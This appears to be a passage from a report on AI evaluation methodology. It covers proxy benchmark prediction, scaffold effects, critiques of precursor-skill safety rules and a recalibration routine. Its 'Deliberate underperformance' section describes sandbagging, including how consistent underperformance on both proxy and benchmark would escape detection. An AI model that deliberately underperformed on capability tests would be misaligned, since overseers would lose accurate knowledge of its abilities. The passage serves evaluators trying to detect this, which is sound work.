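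Predicted rankings usually stay more accurate than predicted scores when the scaffold changes. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) predicted results on eight agent benchmarks from subsets of their own tasks. When other agents with the same scaffold could be in the fitting data, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores and had a rank correlation of 0.95. For scaffolds left out of the fitting, the figures were 65% and 0.92. These results are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best task-selection method for each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, the figures for new scaffolds were 50% and 0.87. A proxy that runs the bare model may do worse, because Ndzomga's subsets were run inside the new scaffold.

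If the scaffold is causing the errors, they will tend to be in the same direction for all models that use it. Researchers can run three or four calibration models in the new scaffold and compare the results with those models' old scores. If every model has gained about the same amount on the logit scale, adding that amount to the predictions is enough. If some have gained far more than others, as in the comparison of Devstral-2 with a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, researchers need to re-run the whole calibration set.

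### Deliberate underperformance

A model might recognise a test of dangerous abilities and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it sandbags only on the proxy, the prediction will be too low. If it also sandbags on the benchmark, both scores will be too low, so the prediction may look accurate and checking it against a full run would not reveal the sandbagging.

A model may be scoring below its ability if it fails easy items but passes harder ones, or if it does much better in ordinary use than in tests. One proposed remedy is to train a copy of the model briefly on correct solutions and test it again. A large jump after very little training would suggest that the ability was already there. This method is practical for software repair, where human solutions are plentiful. Barnett and Thiergart point out that it fails for abilities no human has, because nobody can supply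 the examples.

### Should a precursor test ever trigger a rule?

Some AI companies' safety policies rely on precursor skills. Evaluators decide which skills should appear before a dangerous ability, test for them, and call for precautions when a model shows them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that such rules rest on assumptions that developers should have to state and defend. Four of them matter most here:

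- **The precursor is necessary.** A model can't acquire the dangerous ability without it.
- **The proxy is valid.** A model that fails the short test really lacks the precursor skill.
- **The evaluators got the model's best performance.** Better prompts, tools or training would not have changed the result.
- **The gap is large enough.** The precursor appears early enough for someone to notice it and act.

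Several of these look doubtful for coding. For example, an agent with a command line doesn't need to be able to keep a long running total. GPT-5.5's improvement with advice shows how easily evaluators can underestimate a skill. The gap may also be short. The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose by about 7 points a month over eight months, so an alarm set 10 points below a threshold would have given around six weeks' warning. There may be no gap if general ability raises the precursor and the dangerous ability together.

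Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions and reasons, outside experts to review them, and regulators to halt development if the reasons are inadequate. They think developers can't currently meet this standard for risks from AI systems acting on their own.

An imperfect warning can still be worth a few dollars. Suppose a company runs direct tests every three months and a proxy on every checkpoint in between. Even if the proxy misses half of the dangerous models, it catches the other half earlier than the scheduled tests would, and those tests still cover the rest. Barnett and Thiergart partly agree. They think evaluators should probably run such tests even without being able to justify the assumptions, but that nobody should use the results to argue that a system is safe.

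The two positions are compatible if an alarm can bring a direct test forward but scheduled direct tests still go ahead when there is no alarm. A full run of a target like SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, so there is little excuse for skipping it. Evaluators will be more tempted to skip direct tests that are slow, expensive or dangerous, but these targets are also likely to have few calibration results, which is when the proxy is least reliable.

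### A recalibration routine

Ndzomga suggests maintaining predictions from subsets of a benchmark by refitting after every five to ten new agents, running the full benchmark occasionally, and choosing new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. A sudden jump in ability is also a reason to run the full benchmark. The 0.75 limit needs some care when there are few models, because with ten models, a proxy whose true correlation is 0.90 would fall below the limit by chance roughly one time in ten.

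A routine for a narrow proxy could work as follows:

1. **Record the limits.** Alongside the published details of the fit, state the range of proxy scores it covers and the date by which someone must refit it.
2. **Spot-check with full runs.** Run the target for every model that shows one of the warning signs or whose prediction is close to a threshold. Also run it for about one in five of the others, chosen at random. Checking only unusual or promising models would give a distorted picture of the average error.
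3. **Watch the direction of the errors.** Subtract each prediction from the actual score and keep the sign. Five errors in a row on the same side should happen only about 6% of the time, and two out of five scores outside their 95% intervals only about 2%. Both are somewhat more common in practice, because all the predictions share any error in the fitted line. Either is a good reason to investigate and refit early.
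4. **Refit on schedule.** Before adding the new models to the calibration set, use them to test the old formula, since they are the only models it has never seen. Then check whether the oldest models still belong. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the newest third of their models better from the middle third than from the oldest.
5. **Retire the proxy if it no longer helps.** If the refitted formula can't beat a guess based on the average score or on existing public benchmarks, the short test is no longer worth running.

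Three months is a reasonable first deadline for refitting. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard started with 50 agents in October 2025 and gained 51 more in the next three and a half months, using 17 new types of scaffold. If ten new models appear in a quarter and three of them need full runs on SWE-bench Verified, those three runs cost $1,785, compared with $5,950 for all ten.
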